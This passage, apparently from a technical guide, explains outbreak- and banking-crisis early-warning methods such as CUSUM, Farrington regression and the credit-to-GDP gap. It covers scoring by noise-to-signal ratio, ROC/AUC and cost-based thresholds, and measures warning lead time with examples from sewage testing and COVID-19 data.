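The 0.5 is half the smallest increase the department wants to detect quickly, here one standard deviation. On ordinary days z averages zero, so S tends to fall back towards zero. If the true mean rises by one standard deviation, S climbs by an average of 0.5 a day until it passes the threshold. Subtracting less would make the rule sensitive to trivial increases, and the department would then need a higher threshold to limit false alarms.

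Fricker and colleagues ran the rule on simulated data with no outbreaks and adjusted the threshold until false alarms came 100 days apart on average. The resulting CUSUM thresholds ranged from 2.9 to 4.2, depending on the data. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, also allowed one alarm per 100 days, but they used real hospital records from the Seattle area. They called this an alert rate rather than a false-alarm rate because the records included influenza seasons and probably other outbreaks that nobody had identified.

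The CUSUM is less suited to sudden spikes. A single day with 22 patients is four deviations above the mean and would trigger a C1 alarm, but it raises S from zero only to 3.5. A department concerned about both slow and sudden outbreaks has reason to run both rules.

A fixed mean suits a factory better than a hospital, where counts change with the season and the day of the week. Fricker and colleagues therefore applied the CUSUM to forecast errors. Each day they fitted a regression to up to eight weeks of recent counts, with terms for the trend and the weekday. They used it to predict that day's count and added only the difference between the predicted and actual counts to the running total. In their simulations, this method caught more outbreaks than C1, C2 or C3.

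Small counts need a further change because they do not vary evenly around their mean. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*, on the 2009 pandemic, used a CUSUM designed for the Poisson distribution, the standard statistical model for counts of separate events. This CUSUM works directly with the counts. To distinguish a mean of 13 patients a day from a mean of 10, it would subtract 11 from each day's count and add up the differences.

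### The Farrington regression

A department with several years of records can compare this week with the same season in earlier years. *Getting started with outbreak detection* (Höhle, Riebler and Paul, 2007) shows how to choose the comparison weeks. With five years of data and a margin of three weeks either side, the baseline for the first week of February is 35 weeks from past Januaries and Februaries. The Farrington method fits a regression to this kind of baseline.

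Public Health England, then the country's public health agency, used a later version called Farrington Flexible for weekly reports of infections. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection*, describe how it works:

1. Fit a regression to the weekly counts of recent years, usually five. It includes a trend and a seasonal term that divides the year into ten periods.
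2. Give less weight to past weeks with counts far above what the regression would predict, since these were probably outbreaks.
3. Predict this week's count, along with an upper limit that the count should rarely pass unless there is an outbreak. The limit allows for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution would imply.
4. Divide the excess over the prediction by the distance between the prediction and the limit. A score of 1 or more gives an alarm.

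If the regression predicts 20 cases with a limit of 32, then 26 cases score 0.5 and 35 cases score 1.25. The score puts common and rare infections on one scale, much as percentiles do for countries with steady and volatile reserves. But the method needs years of consistent records, so it is little help with a new syndrome or a hospital that has just started reporting. It also needed adapting for daily monitoring, so Noufaily and colleagues replaced weekly counts with seven-day moving totals.

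### Typical failures

A moving baseline can come to include days from the outbreak it is meant to detect, which raises the alarm limit. Suppose the emergency department in the CUSUM example had used C1 instead. By day five, the previous seven days include four days of the outbreak. The mean has risen from 10 to 11.7 and the standard deviation from 3 to 3.8, which moves the limit from 19 patients to just over 23. As a result, the 17 patients on day five look less unusual than the 16 on day three. C2 leaves the two most recent days out of its baseline, so its limit on day five is only about 20.

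Fricker and colleagues saw this contamination in their simulations. Among large outbreaks, C1 missed more of the long ones than of the shorter ones, because an outbreak that triggered no early alarm became part of the baseline. C2 was affected much less, but its two-day gap offers little protection against an outbreak that builds up over several weeks. Farrington Flexible reduces the influence of outbreaks in earlier years, which would otherwise raise the limit in the same season every year.

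A long credit boom does the same to the trend over several years. The Hodrick–Prescott filter penalises changes in the trend's slope, and a steady rise has none. If the ratio climbs at a constant rate for long enough, the trend catches up and the gap closes while debts are still growing. In an example from Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, the Dutch gap signalled vulnerability from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis, which was partly imported, came in 2008. All of those alarms were too early for a three-year warning window. A larger λ would make the trend adjust more slowly, but it would also make decades of harmless financial development look more like a boom.

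The ratio can also jump for reasons unrelated to a boom. Japan's credit series shifted by roughly 10 percentage points in 1998 because statisticians changed how they compiled it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated a jump of that size and found that its effect on the gap took more than 20 years to vanish, so analysts need to correct such breaks before they run the filter. In Indonesia, the ratio rose by 50 points during the Asian crisis, when a collapsing currency inflated the value of foreign-currency loans. In a recession, the ratio can rise because GDP falls. Dividing credit by a five-year average of GDP would reduce false alarms of this kind, but the resulting gap was slightly less informative overall.

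Reporting delays can hide the most recent part of a rise. If seven of the 17 patients on day five don't reach the database until day six, the count on day five is 10. S then falls from 3.5 to 3.0 instead of rising to 5.33, and the alarm comes a day late. Electronic reporting can shorten this delay. Hoffman, Wilkinson and colleagues (2003), in *Multijurisdictional Approach to Biosurveillance, Kansas City*, found that electronic laboratory reports arrived 2 to 2.7 days sooner than conventional ones, depending on the disease. Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003), in *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, examined six outbreaks that may have been deliberate and found reporting delays of up to 26 days, which no alarm rule can make up for.

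Missing and late reports cause a related problem. If a hospital fails to send its daily list, illness appears to fall, and if two days' lists arrive together, the data look like an outbreak. New York's adjustment for total visits helps because these errors change the total along with the fever count.

### Combining several indicators

Since any one series can fail in these ways, most central banks watch several. The easiest way to combine them is to count alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues give thresholds for four indicators: the credit gap, the debt service ratio for the whole private sector, the debt service ratio for households, and cross-border lending. A country can have up to four alarms, and it is easy to see which indicators raised them. But the count gives every indicator equal weight, regardless of how good it is.

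One remedy is to weight each alarm by the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its false-alarm rate divided by its hit rate. Aldasoro and colleagues report ratios of 0.19 for household debt service, 0.22 for total debt service, 0.26 for the credit gap and 0.27 for cross-border lending. The weights would be about 5.3, 4.5, 3.9 and 3.7, in that order. A country with alarms from both debt service indicators would score 9.8, while one with alarms from the credit gap and cross-border lending would score 7.6.

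That difference means less than it seems to, because household repayments are part of total repayments and the higher score counts some of the same debts twice. The credit gap also gets a low weight partly because it often raises an alarm five to seven years before a crisis, which counts as false under a three-year window. The weighted score is still easy to calculate, but someone who sees only the total can't tell which indicators produced it or why they have those weights.

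An alarm can also require two kinds of evidence at once. Aldasoro and colleagues test a rule that needs a high credit gap and a property price gap, the deviation of inflation-adjusted house prices from their trend, that has exceeded 11 at some point in the previous 12 quarters. The rule looks back because house prices tend to slow before a crisis, so an alarm that needed both gaps to be wide at the same moment would switch off late in the boom. Adding the property condition allows the credit threshold to fall from 9 to 4. The noise-to-signal ratio improves from 0.26 to 0.21, but the share of crises caught falls from 80 to 68 per cent. The rule remains easy to explain, but a central bank that mainly fears missing a crisis may still prefer the credit gap alone.

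All these rules discard information, because a gap of 10 and a gap of 30 both count as one alarm. Logistic regression uses the size of each reading and produces a probability. It multiplies each indicator by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant to get a score x, and converts the score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose, with invented coefficients, that

x = −4 + 0.12 × credit gap + 0.05 × property price gap

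A credit gap of 10 gives a probability of about 6 per cent when property prices are on trend, and 14 per cent when the property price gap is 20. Behn and colleagues used a model of this type to predict vulnerable states. The central bank still needs a threshold, but the threshold now applies to the probability.

The model is transparent because an official can check how much each indicator adds to x. But the coefficients are harder to explain than a threshold, and they may be unreliable. If two indicators usually rise together, it is hard to estimate their separate effects, and adding a few crises to the data can change the coefficients considerably. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also caution that standard regressions can give misleading results with slow-moving series, such as the credit gap.

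Tree-based models can capture combinations of indicators that a simple regression would miss. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt service is above its threshold and, if so, whether house prices have been high. The joint alarm amounts to a small tree that economists wrote by hand. An algorithm can instead choose the questions and thresholds that best separate the run-up to past crises from calm periods. A single tree is easy to read, but small changes in the data may change it a lot, so a random forest averages hundreds of trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees. Software can estimate how much each indicator contributed to a result, but this only summarises the model's behaviour and does not show the full rule.

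The extra flexibility also makes it easier to fit past crises by accident. Aldasoro and colleagues have data on only 30 crises even for the credit gap, the indicator with the widest coverage. They prefer simple indicators partly for this reason and partly because officials tend to ignore signals they can't interpret.

Some authorities combine indicators by judgement, without a formula. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note that the Bank of England adopted 18 core indicators, including the credit gap, to inform its decisions on bank capital. Judgement can take account of a break in the data or an unusual recession, which a fixed rule would miss. It is also the hardest method to test, because nobody can know what a committee would have decided in 1988 with the same 18 indicators.

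## Scoring hits, misses and false alarms

Every alarm rule, from a single threshold to a forest of decision trees, sorts past periods into hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. Analysts usually reduce these four counts to two rates. The hit rate is the share of periods before an event that had an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other periods that had one. A rule can achieve a perfect hit rate by giving an alarm in every period, or avoid all false alarms by never giving one, so analysts need both rates to judge it. The common scores combine the two, but each omits some information.

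### The noise-to-signal ratio

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. It is about 1 for an indicator unrelated to the event, because such an indicator gives alarms equally often whether or not an event follows. A perfect indicator has a ratio of zero.

The ratio depends on the threshold. For example, suppose a central bank has eight quarters of data on the credit gap. Three came before a crisis and had gaps of 12, 9 and 5. The other five had gaps of 10, 6, 3, 1 and −2.

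| Alarm at or above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 33% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 67% | 20% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 67% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.8 |
| −2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The ratio is lowest at a threshold of 12, which misses two of the three pre-crisis quarters. Very high thresholds often have low ratios because they produce so few alarms, and a central bank that simply minimised the ratio could get no warning of most crises. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore minimise it only among thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises. Applying the same rule to quarters gives a threshold of 9 here.

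The two-thirds floor stands in for the policymaker's preferences, which Aldasoro and colleagues say are unknown. A central bank more worried about missing a crisis than about false alarms might well prefer a threshold of 5, which catches all three quarters but has a slightly worse ratio.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible warning threshold. Yildirim and Sanyal (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Early Warning Indicators*, trace it to the Second World War, when analysts used it to study how well radar signals revealed enemy aircraft. Medical researchers began using it in the 1960s to judge diagnostic tests.

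The curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes it. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up each time a pre-crisis quarter passes it and right each time a calm one does. In the example, the curve goes up to 33 per cent, right to 20 per cent, up to 67, right to 40, up to 100, and then right to the far corner. A useless indicator's curve would follow the diagonal, because its two rates rise equally, while a perfect indicator's would reach 100 per cent before moving right.

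The noise-to-signal ratio can also be read from this plot. A line from the bottom left corner to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so the steepest line reaches the curve at the threshold with the lowest ratio.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the plot in one number, from 0.5 for a useless indicator to 1 for a perfect one. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm quarter. The example has 15 such pairs (three times five), and the pre-crisis reading is higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 0.8. An AUC below 0.5 means the indicator tends to fall before a crisis, so the analyst can give the alarm at low readings instead.

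The AUC covers every threshold, so it doesn't help anyone choose one. It can also give the same score to indicators that suit different users. Suppose indicator X catches half of all pre-crisis quarters with no false alarms, but is no better than guessing for the rest. Its curve starts at 50 per cent on the vertical axis and runs straight to the top right corner. Indicator Y's curve rises in a straight line from zero to a hit rate of 100 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. Both have an AUC of 0.75. A central bank that could not tolerate any false alarms would catch half of all pre-crisis quarters with X and none with Y. If it could not tolerate a miss, X would have to signal an alarm in every quarter, while Y would give false alarms in only half of all calm quarters.

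*Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (Bank for International Settlements, 2014) describes the AUC as the average gain over an uninformative signal across all possible preferences between misses and false alarms. That makes it a sensible way to compare indicators when nobody knows how much harm each error does. But an indicator with a lower AUC may better suit a given central bank's preferences.

### The British example

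The data of Aldasoro and colleagues include only two British crises, in 1991 and 2007, so the hit rate on the United Kingdom's ROC curve can only be 100, 50 or zero per cent. Lowering the credit-gap threshold below 9 adds false alarms but no hits, because a threshold of 9 already catches both crises. Raising it above 9 removes false alarms without losing hits until it passes 11.5 and misses the 2007 crisis.

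For Britain alone, the BIS rule would give a threshold of about 11.5, the highest that still catches both crises. The figure of 9 comes from all the countries together. The British threshold looks better in hindsight, but an official in 2005 would have had only the 1991 crisis to learn from. The gap rose above 11.5 before that crisis, so an official seeking the fewest false alarms could have chosen a threshold too high to catch the 2007 crisis. With so few crises, a perfect score on past data can depend on setting the threshold just below the peak of one boom.

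### The results for many countries

Aldasoro and colleagues calculated AUCs separately for each of the 12 quarters before a crisis. To compare the indicators fairly, they used a common sample of 19 crises for which all the series were available. They then looked for thresholds both in that sample and in the largest sample available for each indicator. The table shows the four indicators they kept for the threshold analysis.

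| Indicator | AUC, lowest to highest over 1–12 quarters (common sample) | Threshold | Crises caught (largest sample) | Noise-to-signal ratio (largest sample) | Noise-to-signal ratio (common sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household debt service ratio | 0.67–0.82 | 1.4 | 13 of 19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Total debt service ratio | 0.69–0.84 | 1.8 | 19 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.75–0.81 | 9 | 24 of 30 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
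| Cross-border lending | 0.58–0.77 | 34 | 21 of 29 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The debt service thresholds are in percentage points above the country's own 20-year average, and the cross-border lending threshold is for three-year growth in the ratio of that lending to GDP. Property prices had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.72, and foreign-currency debt between 0.45 and 0.73, depending on how close the crisis was. Aldasoro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the credit gap and total debt service.

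These are good scores, but they rest on few crises. Twelve of the 19 in the common sample belong to the global financial crisis of 2008, so they are far from 19 independent tests. Catching or missing one more crisis changes the hit rate by about five percentage points. It is reassuring that the best threshold for each indicator was the same in both samples, and that household debt service passed its threshold before four of the six crises that came before 2000. But the credit gap's ratio worsened from 0.26 to 0.33 in the smaller sample, because its implied false-alarm rate rose from about 21 to 26 per cent while its hit rate hardly changed. All these figures come from the crises used to choose the thresholds, so they probably overstate performance on new ones.

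The two-thirds floor also affects the results. Both debt service ratios catch just enough crises to meet it, 13 of 19 and 19 of 28. If Aldasoro and colleagues had required three quarters, these two indicators would have needed lower thresholds, and their noise-to-signal ratios would have been worse. The credit gap would have met the stricter floor without any change.

The two halves of the noise-to-signal ratio use different units. Aldasoro and colleagues count hits by crisis, so one alarm anywhere in the 12 quarters beforehand is enough, but they count false alarms by period. Suppose an alarm goes off at random in 20 per cent of quarters, independently each quarter. The chance of at least one alarm in the 12 quarters before a crisis is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. The noise-to-signal ratio is then 0.20 / 0.93, or about 0.22, so an alarm with no predictive value scores better than the credit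 gap.

This way of counting favours the credit gap much less, because the gap moves slowly and its readings in 12 consecutive quarters are nothing like 12 separate chances of a hit. The AUCs are also better evidence here, because each is calculated for a single distance from the crisis, and a random alarm would score 0.5. But the example is a reason not to compare the ratio of a slow indicator with that of a volatile one, such as a share-price index, unless hits and false alarms are counted in the same units.

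### Choosing a threshold from costs

A central bank that can put even rough figures on its errors does not need a two-thirds floor. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) starts from the decision the indicator is supposed to inform. As Yildirim and Sanyal present the argument, the policymaker cannot tell a dangerous boom from normal growth, sees only a noisy signal, and must either act or do nothing.

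Let p be the probability that a crisis is coming, C the cost of acting, and B the loss that action avoids if a crisis does come. B is usually smaller than the full cost of the crisis. If a crisis would cost 100 and higher capital requirements would reduce the damage by a fifth, B is 20. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, both counted by period. Compared with never acting, the average gain per period is

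p × H × (B − C) − (1 − p) × F × C

The first part is the net benefit of acting before a crisis, and the second is the cost of acting when none is coming. Now suppose the central bank lowers its threshold slightly. F rises by a small amount, and H rises by that amount times the slope of the ROC curve. The change is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost:

p × slope × (B − C) > (1 − p) × C

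The curve is usually steep at first and flatter later, so each further reduction in the threshold brings fewer extra hits for the same number of extra false alarms. The central bank should stop at the point where the two sides are equal:

slope = (1 − p)/p × C/(B − C)

With p = 0.05, C = 1 and B = 20, the slope is 19 × 1/19 = 1. The central bank should keep lowering the threshold until one more percentage point of false alarms adds only one more point of hits. If action avoided a loss of 5, the slope would be 4.75 and the threshold much higher. If it avoided a loss of 100, the slope would be 0.19, and the bank should accept many false alarms.

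An uninformative indicator has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it gives no useful threshold for acting. The central bank should then act all the time if p × B is greater than C, and otherwise never. In banking, acting all the time would mean permanently higher capital requirements.

The rule can reverse a ranking based on the noise-to-signal ratio. In the common sample of Aldasoro and colleagues, the credit gap catches 79 per cent of crises with an implied false-alarm rate of 26 per cent, while household debt service catches 68 per cent with a rate of 16 per cent. Moving from household debt service to the credit gap adds about ten points of hits and about ten points of false alarms, a slope of roughly 1. With the costs above, the central bank would be nearly indifferent between them. It should prefer the credit gap if B were 40 and household debt service if B were 10. Household debt service has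 the lower noise-to-signal ratio whatever a crisis costs. This comparison is only illustrative, because the published hit rates are calculated per crisis and the formula needs rates calculated per period.

The same condition is simpler when a model produces probabilities. Acting always costs C and saves B if a crisis comes, so it is worthwhile when the model's probability of a crisis is above C/B. With C = 1 and B = 20, the threshold is 5 per cent. This agrees with the slope of 1, because a reading that is equally common before crises and in calm times leaves the probability of a crisis at its starting value of 5 per cent.

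Using C/B as the threshold also avoids having to search past crises for one. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, criticise the usual practice of estimating a model and then choosing the threshold that would have minimised past losses. They find that such thresholds are unstable as new data arrive and fit old crises at the expense of new ones. One alternative is to fix the threshold beforehand from the policymaker's preferences. But this works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right, and nobody has a precise figure for the cost of a capital requirement or the damage it would prevent.

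Some central bankers state their preferences as weights instead. O'Brien and Wosser, at the Central Bank of Ireland, chose the indicators in *An early warning system for systemic banking crises* partly by their "usefulness", a measure the economists Alessi and Detken proposed in 2011. The policymaker gives a weight w to missed crises and 1 − w to false alarms, so the loss from using an indicator is w × (1 − H) + (1 − w) × F. The loss from ignoring it is the smaller of w and 1 − w. Usefulness is the loss from ignoring the indicator minus the loss from using it.

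In the largest sample, the credit gap has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 21 per cent. With equal weights on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, its usefulness is 0.30 out of a possible 0.50. If the policymaker puts only a fifth of the weight on missed crises, the figure falls slightly below zero, and the policymaker would do better to ignore the indicator. Weights are easier to discuss than monetary losses, but they rest on an unstated assumption about the base rate. Because calm periods far outnumber pre-crisis ones, equal weights on the two rates treat one missed crisis as much worse than one false alarm.

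### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an indicator has a hit rate of 66 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, both counted by period. If 1,000 out of 10,000 periods precede an event, the indicator gives 660 correct alarms. It also gives 1,800 false alarms in the other 9,000 periods, so 27 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 periods precede an event, it gives 66 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so 3 per cent are correct.

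The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

where p is now the base rate. It is often easier to work with odds. The odds of an event after an alarm are the odds beforehand divided by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is 0.30 here. An alarm from this indicator multiplies the odds by 3.3 in both cases. That is a considerable change, but odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 3.3 are still only 1 to 30.

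The AUC is the same in both cases because it depends only on how readings before events differ from readings at other times. If the readings follow two bell curves of equal width, these hit and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.81, roughly the credit gap's best score. Even an outstanding indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. On the same assumption, an indicator with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent has an AUC of about 0.965, but with a base rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of its alarms would be false.

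Aldasoro and colleagues offer a more encouraging rule of thumb for banking, that a crisis follows about half of all alarms in their sample. They add that this figure depends on the sample much more than their thresholds do. If the credit gap's published ratio of 0.26 applied to single periods, half of its alarms would be right only if about 20 per cent of periods preceded a crisis. In a country with one crisis every 30 years and a three-year window, 10 per cent of periods precede a crisis, so about 30 per cent of alarms would be right. To interpret an alarm for one country, an official therefore first needs to know how often that country has crises.

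An indicator can still be useful when the base rate is low, but it usually needs a higher threshold. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives a medical example in which detecting a slow-growing cancer early adds half a year to a patient's life, while a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years because it leads to risky surgery. If 10 per cent of the people screened have the disease, the ROC curve has a slope of 0.9 at the best threshold, where the test catches 80 per cent of cases with a false-positive rate of 17 per cent. If only 1 per cent have it, the slope at the best threshold is 9.9, and the test catches 42 per cent of cases with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

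Keeping the old threshold in the second population would do more harm than good. For every 1,000 people screened, eight of the ten with cancer would gain a total of four years of life, while about 168 people with false positives would lose a total of 8.4 years. With the higher threshold, the gain would be 2.1 years and the loss 0.5. A hospital that copied the threshold from a study of high-risk patients would overlook this harm, even if the test had a high AUC.

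### Precision and probability scores

When someone has to investigate every alarm, a precision–recall curve is often more informative than an ROC curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is another name for the hit rate. The curve plots one against the other at every threshold. A useless indicator has a precision equal to the base rate, so the gap between the curve and the base rate shows how much an alarm raises the probability of an event.

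The difference between ROC curves and precision matters most when events are rare. With a base rate of 1 per cent and a hit rate of 66 per cent, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent is barely visible on an ROC curve, but it cuts precision from 40 to 25 per cent. An epidemiologist following up each alarm would notice immediately, because the share of alarms that are false would rise from about three in five to three in four.

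Precision changes with the base rate, so it doesn't transfer easily from one population to another. In a data set with equal numbers of crisis and calm periods, an indicator with a hit rate of 66 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent has a precision of 77 per cent. In real use, where crises are rarer, its precision could be 3 per cent. The ROC curve is better for comparing indicators across countries with different crisis histories, but readers still need the local base rate to interpret an alarm.

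Neither curve measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model's probabilities are all halved, their order and the AUC stay the same, but a central bank that acts above 5 per cent would now ignore every case whose probability should have been between 5 and 10 per cent. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) notes that earlier critics had objected to this omission. It also describes mathematical links between two probability scores, the Brier score and log loss, and the expected regret of people who act on the forecasts.

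The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none. Lower is better. If the base rate is 10 per cent, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent scores 0.090, while one who always says 40 per cent scores 0.180. Both have an AUC of 0.5, because neither distinguishes one period from another, but the first is much less misleading. A forecaster using the indicator with a 66 per cent hit rate and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate could say 27 per cent after an alarm and 4.5 per cent otherwise, matching how often events actually follow. The score would improve only to 0.081. A Brier score needs to be compared with the score from always stating the base rate, because any forecast close to zero will look accurate when events are rare.

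Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalises misplaced confidence heavily. If a crisis occurs, the penalty is 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent, 4.6 for a forecast of 1 per cent, and infinite for a forecast of zero. Log loss therefore suits a central bank for which an unexpected crisis is the worst outcome. With only 20 or 30 crises in the data, however, one very confident miss can decide which of two models has the better score.

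Probability scores are most useful when the response can vary with the risk, or when several users with different costs rely on the same forecast. For example, a supervisor might ask banks for more data when the risk reaches 5 per cent but raise capital requirements only at 20 per cent. For a single yes-or-no decision with known costs, the average gain from the cost formula is the more direct measure, because it counts only the errors that the chosen threshold would produce.

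## Measuring how much warning time an indicator gives

An indicator can have a high AUC and still leave nobody time to act, because an alarm just before a crisis also counts as a hit. Analysts therefore need to measure lead time separately.

### Where the days go

After something changes, someone collects data on it, and a laboratory or statistics office produces a figure and reports it. An alarm rule then flags the figure, and a person checks that the flag isn't an error. The response can begin only after these steps, and it takes time too.

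A hypothetical town tests its sewage for a virus that infected people shed. The amount of virus in the sewage starts to rise on Monday 1 June, and hospital admissions start to rise a week later.

| Date | Step | Days before admissions rise |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | Virus levels in the sewage start to rise | 7 |
| Tuesday 2 June | Staff at the treatment plant collect a sample | 6 |
| Thursday 4 June | The laboratory reports the result | 4 |
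| Friday 5 June | The alarm rule flags it | 3 |
| Saturday 6 June | An epidemiologist rules out an error | 2 |
| Monday 8 June | Hospital admissions start to rise | 0 |

Comparing the two curves afterwards would show a lead of seven days, but the health department has only two days' warning. That is enough if the hospital can postpone routine operations at a day's notice. If the hospital needs four days to bring in extra nurses, they will arrive two days after admissions start to rise.

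A more cautious alarm rule would give less warning. If the department waits for a second high sample, collected on Friday 5 June, and the later steps take as long as before, the checked alarm comes on Tuesday 9 June, a day too late. But the second sample would also prevent some false alarms, so a lead time means little without the false-alarm rate of the same rule.

The department may also have other sources of information. If family doctors' reports would have revealed the outbreak by Sunday 7 June, testing the sewage gains only one day. Whether the tests are worth paying for depends on that extra day. The department would still have two days to act before admissions rise, and this determines which responses are possible.

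Many early claims about sewage testing for COVID-19 were based on samples that laboratories had analysed retrospectively. Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021) argued in *Making waves* that a fair assessment of warning time must include the time needed to analyse samples and report results.

### Banking crises by horizon

In banking, these steps take months, and banks then have a year to meet a higher capital requirement. Suppose an indicator passes its threshold a year before a crisis and the figures take four months to appear. Even if the central bank acts at once, the deadline for the extra capital falls four months after the crisis begins. If the indicator passes its threshold three years ahead, the central bank has 20 months to decide.

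Officials usually watch a trend for a while before changing policy, so they are likely to use up some of the warning time. For this reason, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) want a signal at least a year and a half to two years before a crisis, although they use one year as the minimum in their tests. Their paper, *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, is an early draft of their work on the costs of each kind of error.

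Drehmann and Juselius also argue that a signal can come too early, by which they mean more than about five years ahead. Booms are popular because people are making money and more households can buy a home, so officials who restrain lending will face criticism and claims that this time is different. That pressure can weaken the policy long before the danger arrives. Once a signal appears, Drehmann and Juselius want it to stay on, because officials change policy gradually and would get contradictory guidance from an alarm that keeps switching on and off.

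One study tested four indicators on quarterly data from 27 countries, with 25 crises. It first counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed at any time within five years. It then calculated a separate AUC for each of the 20 quarters before a crisis. For the fifth quarter, for example, it used only the reading from five quarters before, out of the 20 quarterly readings before each crisis.

| Indicator | AUC for a crisis at any time within five years | AUC for individual quarters |
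|---|---|---|
| Debt service ratio | 0.91 | Close to 0.90 one quarter before the crisis, then falls steadily at longer horizons; indistinguishable from chance by the end of the fifth year |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.93 | Around 0.80 throughout, with a high of 0.84 in the second year before the crisis and a low of 0.75 in the fifth |
| Property price gap | 0.80 | Best two to three years before the crisis; indistinguishable from chance shortly before it |
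| GDP growth | 0.75 | Indistinguishable from chance except in the last two quarters, when growth tends to be low |

A long window can be misleading. Drehmann and Juselius conclude, for example, that the AUC of 0.75 for GDP growth was essentially an artefact of the five-year window. An official who relied on slowing growth would get at most six months' warning.

The debt service ratio is most accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis, when it is too late to raise capital requirements. Its median, measured against each country's own average, triples over the four years before a crisis and peaks around its start. The credit gap is already wide three to five years ahead and then grows more slowly. The abstract of Drehmann and Juselius's 2013 working paper also ranks the credit gap best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio best at shorter ones.

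These results don't give officials a timetable for switching from one indicator to the other, because Drehmann and Juselius warn that future crises won't follow the average pattern, and an official cannot know how many quarters remain. A high debt service ratio may still justify measures that work quickly, such as closer inspection of banks' loans. *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit*, a later BIS paper, extends the ratio back to 1920 for ten advanced economies and finds that it rises before crises and falls afterwards. This makes the general pattern more credible but doesn't show how many quarters of warning to expect.

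### Digital traces of COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached the United States, researchers hoped that people's online behaviour would reveal outbreaks before test results did. Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2020), in *An Early Warning Approach to Monitor COVID-19 Activity with Multiple Digital Traces*, compared several data sources at state level from January to June 2020, including Google searches for "fever", tweets about COVID-19, doctors' searches of a medical reference service and readings from internet-connected thermometers. They fitted an exponential curve to 14 days of data from each source and recorded an "uptrend" once they were at least 95 per cent sure that the signal was growing. They also merged the sources into a combined indicator.

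The combined indicator turned upwards a median of 29 days before deaths and 19.5 days before confirmed cases, but it had no lead over visits for influenza-like illness above the number expected in a normal flu season. Deaths rise late because people who die of COVID-19 typically die about 20 days after their symptoms begin. Confirmed cases rose late because tests were scarce, so part of the 19.5-day lead reflects how slowly the country found cases in early 2020. Visits for flu-like symptoms don't depend on a COVID-19 test, but the reports take 5 to 12 days to appear and can't distinguish COVID-19 from similar illnesses.

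Tweets were the earliest signal in 35 states, but Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage influences tweets and searches. Because the virus was spreading to nearly every state in spring 2020, tweets prompted by national news would have looked like successful local warnings almost everywhere. The searches for "fever" are better evidence because they typically rose within three days of the thermometer readings, which suggests that many came from people who were ill.

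An indicator also has to improve on forecasts made from recent case counts alone. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested this in 306 American hospital regions from June to December 2020. They predicted case rates 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier, then added each of five indicators in turn to see whether the forecasts improved. Three indicators came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey on Facebook, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

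The gains were modest and generally shrank at longer horizons. The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. Only the Google searches improved the forecasts on average when cases were rising, which is when a health department most needs a warning.

Reporting delays can cancel an indicator's lead. Case counts appeared after one day, the survey after two, and the insurance claims after three to five, with revisions for weeks afterwards. If claims start to rise three days before cases but take four days to appear, both increases become visible on the same day. McDonald and colleagues allowed for these delays by using only the figures available on each prediction date, except for the Google data. Those took at least a week to appear throughout 2020, but they treated them as immediate because the delay was avoidable. That is reasonable in a study of what searches could offer, but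 the Google data were the only indicator that helped in upswings, and no health department had them that early.

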